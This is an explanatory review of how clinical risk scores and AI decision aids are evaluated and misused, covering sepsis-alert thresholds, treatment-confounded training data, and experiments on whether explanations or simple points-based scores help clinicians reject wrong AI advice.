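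Real hospitals differ in more than how common the condition is. Wong and colleagues calculated the cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for hospitals evaluating the model. That cut-off would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. At Emory it would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alarms than a cut-off of 37.

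Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups of patients, although the example above assumed they were constant. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. At a cut-off of 25, its overall sensitivity was 62% and its overall specificity was 87.6%. The third row below shows what to expect in the youngest and oldest patients if those overall figures applied to them.

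| | Under 34 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Specificity in this age group | 99.2% | 67.8% |
| Expected share of flagged patients with sepsis | 3% | 27% |
| Actual share of flagged patients with sepsis | 23% | 14% |

The expectation is badly wrong in both columns. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, but an alert was less likely to be correct there because the model flagged nearly a third of the older patients who never developed sepsis. The calculation from prevalence is still valid, but it requires the model's sensitivity and specificity for the patients in question, which hospitals seldom have.

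Research on triage software often doesn't evaluate performance at the cut-off. In a review of 27 studies, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) found that AI-assisted triage models usually had good AUCs, but this did not show that they were better at the thresholds where staff have to act. Using their own modelling, they project 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits, though these figures depend on the assumed prevalence and threshold.

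Many medical cut-offs are round numbers, and treatment can change abruptly at them even though a patient's risk does not. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, describe guidance that recommended a CT scan of the lungs when D-dimer, a blood test for clotting, was above 500 ng/mL, although some hospitals used 460 or 470. Patients at 495 and 505 are nearly identical, but only the second would normally get the scan. Researchers can therefore compare outcomes for patients on either side of the cut-off to find out whether the scan helps patients near it.

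Intensive care records suggest that such cut-offs can do harm. In recent data, the risk of death peaked at creatinine levels of about 3 to 5 mg/dL and was lower at very high levels. Risk would be expected to keep rising, because creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6, so the sickest patients probably got aggressive treatment while some moderately ill ones waited. Risk also climbed as sodium rose above the healthy range, then fell beyond the round figure of 150. These records are not experiments, so they can't prove that the cut-offs caused deaths, but they do indicate where a hospital should look for harm.

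Seeing how a score is calculated gives a nurse limited help with thresholds. The calculation shows which patients are borderline, but not what share of patients with a given total will deteriorate on the nurse's ward.

### The number answers a different question

Epic's model gives scores from 0 to 100, which look like percentages, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. In their hospitals, the cut-off that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was only 9. Of the patients flagged at that cut-off, 11% had sepsis, so a flag is a reason to examine the patient rather than a diagnosis.

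The word "sepsis" can also mean different things. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients, sepsis occurred in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of encounters, and the model's AUC was 0.89, 0.85 or 0.94 respectively.

Tuttle and colleagues identify another confusion, over what an accuracy figure measures. With a cut-off of 25 and each hospital stay counted once, 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. But a nurse responding to an alert wants to know whether the patient is about to get worse. When scores were judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only about 4% of the high scores were right, or 24 false alarms for each correct one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Both calculations are valid, but a hospital that buys the model based on the first will have a higher workload than it expects.

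Another mistake is to read high risk as a sign that treatment will help. *Clinical dichotomania* (2023) reanalysed a trial of irbesartan, a drug that protects the kidneys, in patients with varying amounts of protein in their urine. In relative terms, the drug reduced the risk of kidney disease more in patients with middling amounts than in those with the lowest or highest amounts. Some patients are at high risk because their illness is too advanced for treatment to help, and treatment would harm others, like the Nevada patient with failing kidneys whose sepsis alert called for fluids.

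The hardest misreading to detect comes from the data that developers learn from. Hospitals treat their patients, so records show how patients fared with treatment. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) distinguishes two quantities that are easy to mix up:

- P(Y = 1 | A = a), the share of patients with a bad outcome among those who happened to receive treatment a
- P(Yᵃ = 1), the share who would have a bad outcome if everyone received treatment a

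Patients' risk under the care they usually get can differ greatly from their risk without it, because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose that pneumonia kills 20% of patients with asthma if they get ordinary care, but that doctors know this and send them straight to intensive care, where 8% die. Among other patients, who get ordinary care, 10% die. A model trained on these records will correctly predict that patients with asthma die less often. If a triage nurse then uses it to decide who can do without intensive care, patients with asthma will be among the first to go without it, and their risk of death will rise to 20%.

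Those numbers are invented, but real data show the same pattern. In a historical set of pneumonia records, the odds of death were about 20% lower for patients with asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. All three groups should have been at higher risk, and the most plausible reason they weren't is that they were treated promptly and effectively.

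Epic's first model had a related flaw. Its inputs included antibiotics, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. According to Singh, Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. A doctor who took the score as a second opinion could therefore have been counting their own suspicion twice.

A points-based format doesn't remove the problem. *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (2025) presents a method for learning whole-number points and cut-offs together. The method has to leave out patients in the data who have no reliable risk label, unless the developer makes assumptions about the treatment's effects or analyses them.

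But here an interpretable model can have an advantage. If a chart listed "asthma: minus 2 points", many nurses would object at once. Researchers found the pneumonia pattern with a model whose separate effects they could plot, and it would have been much harder to see in a random forest. The advantage is greatest when the error is absurd. If asthma should add 4 points and the chart listed only 1, the chart would look reasonable but still understate the danger. Deleting the "minus 2" line would remove the absurd error, but patients with asthma would still score too low. Nurses also can't learn from a list of points, however clear, whether the treatment would work.

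## Do explanations attached to opaque models help?

A nurse who reads "asthma: minus 2 points" on a chart can object to it. Opaque models don't show how they score each factor, so developers often attach a post-hoc explanation, hoping clinicians will notice when the model's reasons are bad. Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could limit the harm from biased models, although nobody had established that they do.

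A good explanation would make clinicians reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, whereas a merely persuasive one would make them accept more of both. If the software is usually right, persuasion alone raises average accuracy, so average accuracy can't show whether clinicians are spotting errors.

### Lists of reasons and heat maps

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician worked through five scenarios without advice and 12 with a recommendation, which was wrong a third of the time. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but attributed each one to a different machine-learning model, so that clinicians would not form a general view of the software's accuracy.

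Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with one of three kinds:

- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes
- a feature list, which highlighted four items in the patient's history that had supposedly shaped the prediction
- prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia

Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had graded 24 antidepressants for each patient, giving 1 for the best choices, 0.5 for fair ones and 0 for the worst. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. With advice, they averaged:

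| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations made a significant difference when the recommendation was right. When it was wrong, clinicians who saw the feature list scored lowest, and only their score was significantly below 0.357.

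That is weaker evidence against feature lists than it looks, because 0.357 is the score with no advice. A fairer comparison is with the score for the same wrong advice without an explanation, which differs by only 0.036, well within the margin of error. The experiment provides no evidence that feature lists protect clinicians, but it doesn't establish that they do extra harm.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the feature list may have misled people because it contained so little information, citing earlier research in which people judged explanations with fewer causes more probable. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on clinicians' confidence or on how helpful they found the recommendation, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed any harm.

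A heat map over a chest X-ray offers a more direct test, because it can show that a model is relying on the wrong part of the image. Jabbour and colleagues ran that test in 2022 and 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two patients without AI help and six with an AI model's ratings. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model.

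Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map, according to the University of Michigan. Under the biased models, the map highlighted irrelevant features. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. Accuracy without AI was 73%, and it changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

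| | Rating only | Rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points, mostly because they diagnosed illnesses that the patients did not have. The heat map recovered about 2 of those points, and that difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that range, more than a third of the loss would have remained.

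Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the bad heat maps to be obvious and expected participants to notice them. The maps did show the fault, but most participants apparently either didn't look or didn't know how to interpret it. Participants were also younger than average and worked online, where nobody else could see the screen and ask why the ribs were highlighted.

Heat maps also seem to add little when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons among the most reliable. They read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

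### Explanations written by language models

Generated text is easier to read than a heat map, which could make it more useful or only more convincing. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested generated explanations on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Everyone saw a model's prediction and its stated confidence. Some also saw a heat map, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

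The lay participants had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The model was right about ten of them. Participants' accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Help | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Generated text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, adding generated text made both the gain from correct predictions and the loss from wrong ones about one and a half times as large. Because the model was usually right, people who read the text still improved most on average, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. On these figures, the text would raise average accuracy more than the prediction alone if the model was right more than about 58% of the time. A persuasive explanation of a good model can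 therefore help lay people overall while making them more likely to accept its mistakes.

The physicians had a much harder task, naming the disease from a photograph without a history or an examination. Working alone, they got it right with their first choice only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised that by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

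It may have, but physicians who start at 11.5% have little accuracy to lose. To allow for the difficulty, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more often. But their measure of deference has a similar weakness, because it counted participants as deferential if they got cases right only when the AI was right. Each participant saw only two or three cases with wrong advice, and a physician could easily miss all of them without following the AI. The physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer and its text before making their own diagnosis.

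Zewe's MIT News article on the study's publication in Nature Medicine, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with a prediction and no explanation. The averages support this, with physicians gaining 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 from the prediction with generated text. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better, so the text may have done no harm.

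The format of the text may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

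The radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. The gains from the short answer (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not significant. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. They also recorded how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, using the first item for the list:

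| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning looks much safer than the list, but no safer than the short answer. Radiologists agreed with about 30% of wrong diagnoses whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or the short answer. They were also just as willing to accept a right diagnosis when the reasoning behind it was wrong, which suggests that they were judging the diagnosis and paying little attention to the reasoning.

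Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 for the short answer and 13 for the first item on the list. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but that analysis left out the cases where GPT-4's help had mattered more.

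The result for the list is a warning, because listing alternatives looks like good medical practice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete, so radiologists stop looking for others.

### Why the same explanation helps one clinician and not another

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied how individual clinicians reacted to a model's estimates and explanations. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from ultrasound images of the fetal head. They judged 65 images at each of three stages, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well.

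The explanation showed which parts of earlier images the model had matched to parts of the new one. Unlike a SHAP list or GPT-4V's text, these comparisons were part of the model's own calculation, although the rest of the network was too complex to follow.

The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was not significant, and practice could explain it because everyone saw the explanations last. At that stage, six participants improved by up to 7.1 days and four got worse by up to 4.6 days.

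One of the two who improved most said that the explanations had increased their trust and understanding, and their agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so anyone who copied its estimates would have improved. Another participant, whose agreement fell from 97% to 69%, lost interest in the model after seeing the explanations and stopped looking at its estimates. A third wanted no explanation beyond proof that the model was accurate.

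Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a participant moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and did not when it was further away. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, which is not a significant difference. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who found the explanations helpful were more likely to improve, but a hospital would learn who they were only after introducing the tool.

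Ten people are too few to show how common each reaction is. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally measure the fetal head rather than estimate gestational age by eye. But the range of reactions makes it risky to approve an explanation just because it worked on average.

### Why explanations fail to expose errors

An explanation usually supports a model's output without testing it. In the dermatology experiment, GPT-4V started from the model's prediction and wrote reasons for it. When the model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V cited the mole's mismatched halves. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly.

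The same thing can happen with a list of findings. Suppose software wrongly flags a patient for sepsis because of a fast pulse and a fever. The list shows "pulse" and "temperature", and the nurse checks both and finds them accurate. But many patients without sepsis have a fast pulse and a fever, so the check confirms the inputs without testing the prediction. It may even make the nurse more confident in the prediction.

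Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a kind of support that is easier to check. They gave 46 dermatology physicians an AI system that cited its sources and asked them to judge whether each source supported the system's answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers only cases in which either the physician or the system, but not both, was initially right.

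| | No source seemed to support the answer | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians switched to the system's right answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Physicians kept their own right answer when the system was wrong | 92.0% | 34.8% |

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources. The system was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found a supporting source, and 65.8% when they did not. Apparent support was therefore especially dangerous when the system was wrong. But the second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random. Some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

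An explanation may also misrepresent the model. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it represents what the model computes) from its completeness (whether it gives enough detail to understand the computation). They argue that no explanation of an opaque model can be both perfectly faithful and perfectly complete, because it would then amount to the model itself, and the model would no longer be opaque.

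That argument proves less than it seems to, because an explanation can leave out most of a calculation and still reveal a fault, as Jabbour's heat maps did. In practice, though, a clinician can't tell what an explanation has left out or distorted. Nicolson and colleagues cite research showing that many heat-map methods produce pictures that do not depend on the underlying model. GPT-4V was a separate system from the model whose predictions it explained, so it had no access to the reasons for those predictions.

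More faithful explanations would not be enough, because clinicians still have to look at them and understand them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 19 intensive care doctors in a simulation room with a mannequin. The doctors prescribed fluid and a blood pressure drug for patients with sepsis, then saw an AI recommendation with four explanations and could change their doses.

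Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 in safe scenarios. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation about 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could be chance in such a small group. So the doctors seem to have noticed that something was wrong, but there is no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to find out what. They still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations.

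Understanding an explanation can also take specialist knowledge. A doctor may know that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia but not realise that a bright patch over a bone on a heat map means the model is using bone density. None of Nicolson's participants had used heat maps to analyse images before.

### When explanations do help

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) summarises a rule from research by Vasconcelos and colleagues: an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking easy enough to be preferable to blind acceptance. If software warns only that a list of 12 drugs contains a dangerous interaction, a doctor would need 66 searches to check every pair. Naming the two drugs reduces this to one search and makes a false warning easy to reject. Pointing out a mole's uneven border does not help in the same way, because the difficult part is deciding whether the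 border indicates cancer.

In some experiments, explanations did help clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment with both right and wrong recommendations, in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Eleven of the 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but some of those also found over-reliance, particularly when explanations were highly reassuring or time was short.

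Other favourable results are harder to interpret. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, lay people answered questions about radiology reports. When the AI advice was right, accuracy on questions that people tended to get wrong without AI was 76.4% without an explanation and 88.9% with one. That is a real benefit, but an explanation that was only persuasive would produce it too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from the clinical literature that nearly every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. The larger experiments fit this conclusion better than the hope that explanations improve that judgement.

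Explanations might still help clinicians know when to be unsure. Among the physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with generated text and 0.08 without AI, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. When the AI was wrong, the other explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy, but generated text did not. A physician who is rightly unsure can ask a colleague or order a test, although the experiment didn't offer those options. Among lay people, generated text made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

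Explanations may be most useful before clinicians start using a model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of records. One of its strong predictors turned out to be a visit from a priest. Such a model could go badly wrong in a hospital where priests visit at other times. A review team can study explanations for hundreds of patients, recognise the pattern and remove the input. A nurse who sees the explanation for one patient is much less likely to notice the pattern and cannot fix the model.

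### How far the results apply to triage

*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), by Gomez, Wang and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to triage, because it tested decisions about how soon a patient should see a specialist. For each patient with glaucoma, an eye disease that can destroy sight, 87 optometrists chose between referral within three months, referral in three to 12 months, and no referral for now. They judged cases in sets of five, with a different kind of help for each set. One recommendation in each assisted set was wrong.

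| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and SHAP list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51% | 58% | 60% |
| Agreement with all recommendations | – | 72% | 78% |
| Agreement with the wrong recommendation | – | 77% | 92% |

The list showed the three most influential findings, but not how much each had contributed. It raised agreement with the wrong recommendation by 15 percentage points. Judging by the overall figures, agreement with right recommendations rose only from about 71% to 75%. Optometrists therefore accepted wrong advice at least as readily as right advice, and the list seems to have widened the gap.

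Gomez and colleagues urge caution because each optometrist saw only one wrong recommendation in each format. Some optometrists would have made the same mistake without advice. Still, they were judging urgency with a SHAP list like one that hospital software might display, and the list did not visibly help them catch errors.

A triage nurse can count a patient's breaths again much more easily than someone reading a scan can decide whether a heat map makes sense. A list of the inputs behind a score should therefore help nurses catch wrong inputs more than these experiments suggest. It helps less when the measurements are right but the prediction is wrong, because a nurse who receives a deterioration alert has to judge something that has not happened yet, whereas a radiologist can compare an explanation with disease already visible on the scan.

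Most alerts from a ward score may be false, so an explanation that helps a nurse dismiss them quickly could save a lot of work even if it never prevents a commission error. An explanation that appears only with an alert cannot reduce omission errors, because unflagged patients get no explanation.

Few of the participants were nurses, and most had no other patients waiting. The nursing students who monitored intensive care patients in the Ohio State experiment did not benefit significantly from highlighted data beside a prediction. Explanations also take time to read. The optometrists typically spent 28 seconds on a case with a recommendation alone and 33 seconds with a SHAP list. The extra five seconds matter little for a single referral, but a nurse with a screen full of alerts may stop reading the lists.

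## Do simple points-based scores reduce misuse?

Hospitals could avoid poor explanations by using models that don't need explaining. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop SLIM, RiskSLIM and GroupFasterRisk, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that developers should build interpretable models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, and that this might prevent some of the bad decisions that opaque models now cause in courts and hospitals.

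### What users could do with a visible calculation

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, but her argument also applies to triage scores.

With an interpretable model, users see the real calculation. If post-hoc explanations are right in 90% of cases, users can't tell which 10% are wrong.

A short list of inputs leaves less room for mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, and Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half the forms will contain at least one error. At that error rate, if errors are independent, 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain an error, compared with 7% of NEWS2 charts, which have seven entries.

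Users of a points-based score can also see which factors it leaves out and allow for them. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, so judges have to weigh that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing.

Finally, developers can find faults by reading an interpretable model. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. If developers instead use a second model to explain an opaque one, they have to troubleshoot both.

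The argument for simple points-based scores mixes up the benefits of having few inputs with the benefits of letting users see how the score is calculated. Rudin notes that COMPAS, a score used to predict reoffending, would apparently count as interpretable if its owner published it. But it would still need more than 130 answers, and staff would still mistype some of them.

More importantly, the argument describes what users could do, and busy nurses may never do it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later overview of the field, acknowledges that experiments with users have had some "nonintuitive results".

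Supporters of simple scores often make four claims together, but each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about simple scores | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Easier to understand | People predict the model's output more accurately |
| Easier to audit | Developers and reviewers find more of its faults before release |
| More trusted | Clinicians are more willing to use it |
| More correctly used | Clinicians reject more wrong scores without rejecting more right ones, and apply the score to the right patients and decisions |

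### Auditing: how developers found the asthma rule

The best evidence on auditing comes from work on pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a US project tried to predict which patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could recover at home. Its most accurate model was a neural network, which is opaque. On one set of records, the network's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the project never used the network on patients.

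The project was also testing a program that learned simple if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the modellers noticed the rule and asked the project's doctors about it at the next meeting. The doctors attributed it to the faster, more aggressive treatment these patients got. The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same records.

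The team knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, but rejected it because nobody could tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the network might rate them as safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could fix it by changing a single weight.

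Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each finding, along with a few terms for pairs of findings. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than that of a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843).

The curves showed the asthma pattern again, along with a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain. The team had missed the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it. Reading one interpretable model therefore doesn't reveal everything another model has learned from the same records.

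The heart rate curve showed a different problem. For 91% of patients the recorded value was 0, which meant either that the pulse was normal or that nobody had measured it. No patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered a real pulse of 80, the model would receive a value unlike any in its training data.

Developers found these problems before any nurse or doctor had used the models on a patient. Caruana says that nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule, but the modellers needed doctors to explain it. The additive model had 56 terms, far too many to add up at the bedside. These discoveries are good evidence that developers should read their models before releasing them, but they don't show that nurses would catch such errors during a shift.

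An auditor also has to know how a hospital will use the score. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths would want to keep the asthma pattern, but a hospital deciding whom to admit would need to correct it. Caruana also warns that removing asthma from the data does not solve the problem, presumably because the model could learn the same pattern from related findings. It is better to keep asthma in the data and edit the finished model.

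Developers can also audit opaque models, though this is harder. Rudin describes a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's illness. Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the problem.

### Experiments with visible formulas

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

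The first experiment had two versions of the model. One used only two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the model's predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions almost always predicted the same price, so the main difference was in how the researchers presented the model.

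Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed most accurately, which supports the claim that simple models are easier to understand. But they followed the predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model without its formula. They should have followed the predictions more closely for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants.

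The study also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its prediction far too high. Participants did well if they noticed the odd layout and estimated a lower price.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Participants corrected it less |
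| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Participants corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price alone first | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | Nothing drew attention to the layout | Participants corrected it less |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

The results were less consistent for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, perhaps because its layout was less unusual.

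Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. This fits the fourth experiment, where a warning removed the difference. Anchoring may also have contributed in the first two experiments, where people who could see the formula had already used it to work out the high price. A nurse who adds up a NEWS2 total is in a similar position. But anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the difference remained when there was no warning.

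This experiment comes close to directly testing whether people adjust for what a simple model leaves out. The two-input formula plainly left out the number of bedrooms, which was shown on the same screen. Participants could have used it to correct the prediction, but seeing the formula made them less likely to do so.

Nurses might do better because they know that a pulse of 135 is alarming, whereas most people have little idea what a third bathroom is worth in Manhattan. Nurses can also look at the patient. The experiments show that a visible formula can fail to help and can even make an error harder to catch, but they don't show that a NEWS2 chart distracts nurses.

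The formula did help the researchers design the misleading apartment, because they could see how much weight it gave to bathrooms. This would have been harder with an opaque model.

People may not find interpretable models easier to understand. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this in *It's Just Not That Simple* with two studies, one of 168 people who worked in education and one of 168 who worked in real estate. Each person saw one interpretable model, either a linear formula or a decision tree, and one opaque model, with or without a SHAP explanation. They had to predict each model's output for a student or a house, then name the model's most important input.

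Participants did about equally well with both kinds of model but rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree often named the input at the top as the most important, whether or not it was.

Each participant did each task only once per model, and everyone first saw a summary of which inputs mattered most. That summary may have given people with an opaque model most of the information they needed for the tasks. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that the question about the most important input confused some people. None of the models was a points-based score. Participants also never had to decide whether to accept a prediction, so the study isn't evidence about reliance. It is still a reason to test whether users understand a model, even if its type counts as interpretable.

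### The missing comparison among clinicians

No experiment seems to have compared clinicians using a points-based score with clinicians using an opaque model that makes the same predictions, some of them wrong. Counting how many right and wrong predictions each group accepted would directly test whether the points-based score reduces misuse.

The nearest substitute for a direct test is a Vienna study, *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023). In it, 32 physicians reviewed the records of 59 critically ill patients and estimated each one's chance of surviving if admitted to intensive care. The physicians then saw a computed estimate and could revise their own. They believed the estimates came from two AI systems. In fact, each patient had a single predetermined estimate, and the "systems" differed only in that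 one also displayed the factors that had supposedly influenced it.

The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the factors and 0.35 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. In 30% of cases the physicians did not change their estimate.

Laxar and colleagues invented some of the factors and generated their importance at random, and some physicians questioned them. A real explanation might have had a different effect. The experiment also measured how far physicians moved towards the advice, not whether moving made them more accurate. It tested an explanation added to the advice, whereas a points-based score shows its whole calculation.

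### Trust in simple scores

The evidence that clinicians like simple scores is more consistent, though much of it comes from interviews and opinion. *Machine learning in the assessment and management of acute gastrointestinal bleeding* attributes the widespread use of scorecards such as the Glasgow-Blatchford score to clinicians' preference for models they understand, even when their accuracy may not be excellent. In *An Evaluation of Clinician and Informatician Perspectives on Medication Harm Risk Prediction*, hospital clinicians said that transparency about how a score works was critical for trust, and they also wanted evidence that the tool was accurate and useful.

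Clinicians may accept a complex model if someone explains it first. *Barriers and Opportunities Regarding Implementation* reports a survey of emergency physicians about a machine-learning model for acute heart failure. After learning how it worked, only 8% disagreed that they would feel comfortable using such a model to help with decisions. Some still worried about its inputs and how the algorithm worked. The AgentScore panel put great weight on testing with outside patients.

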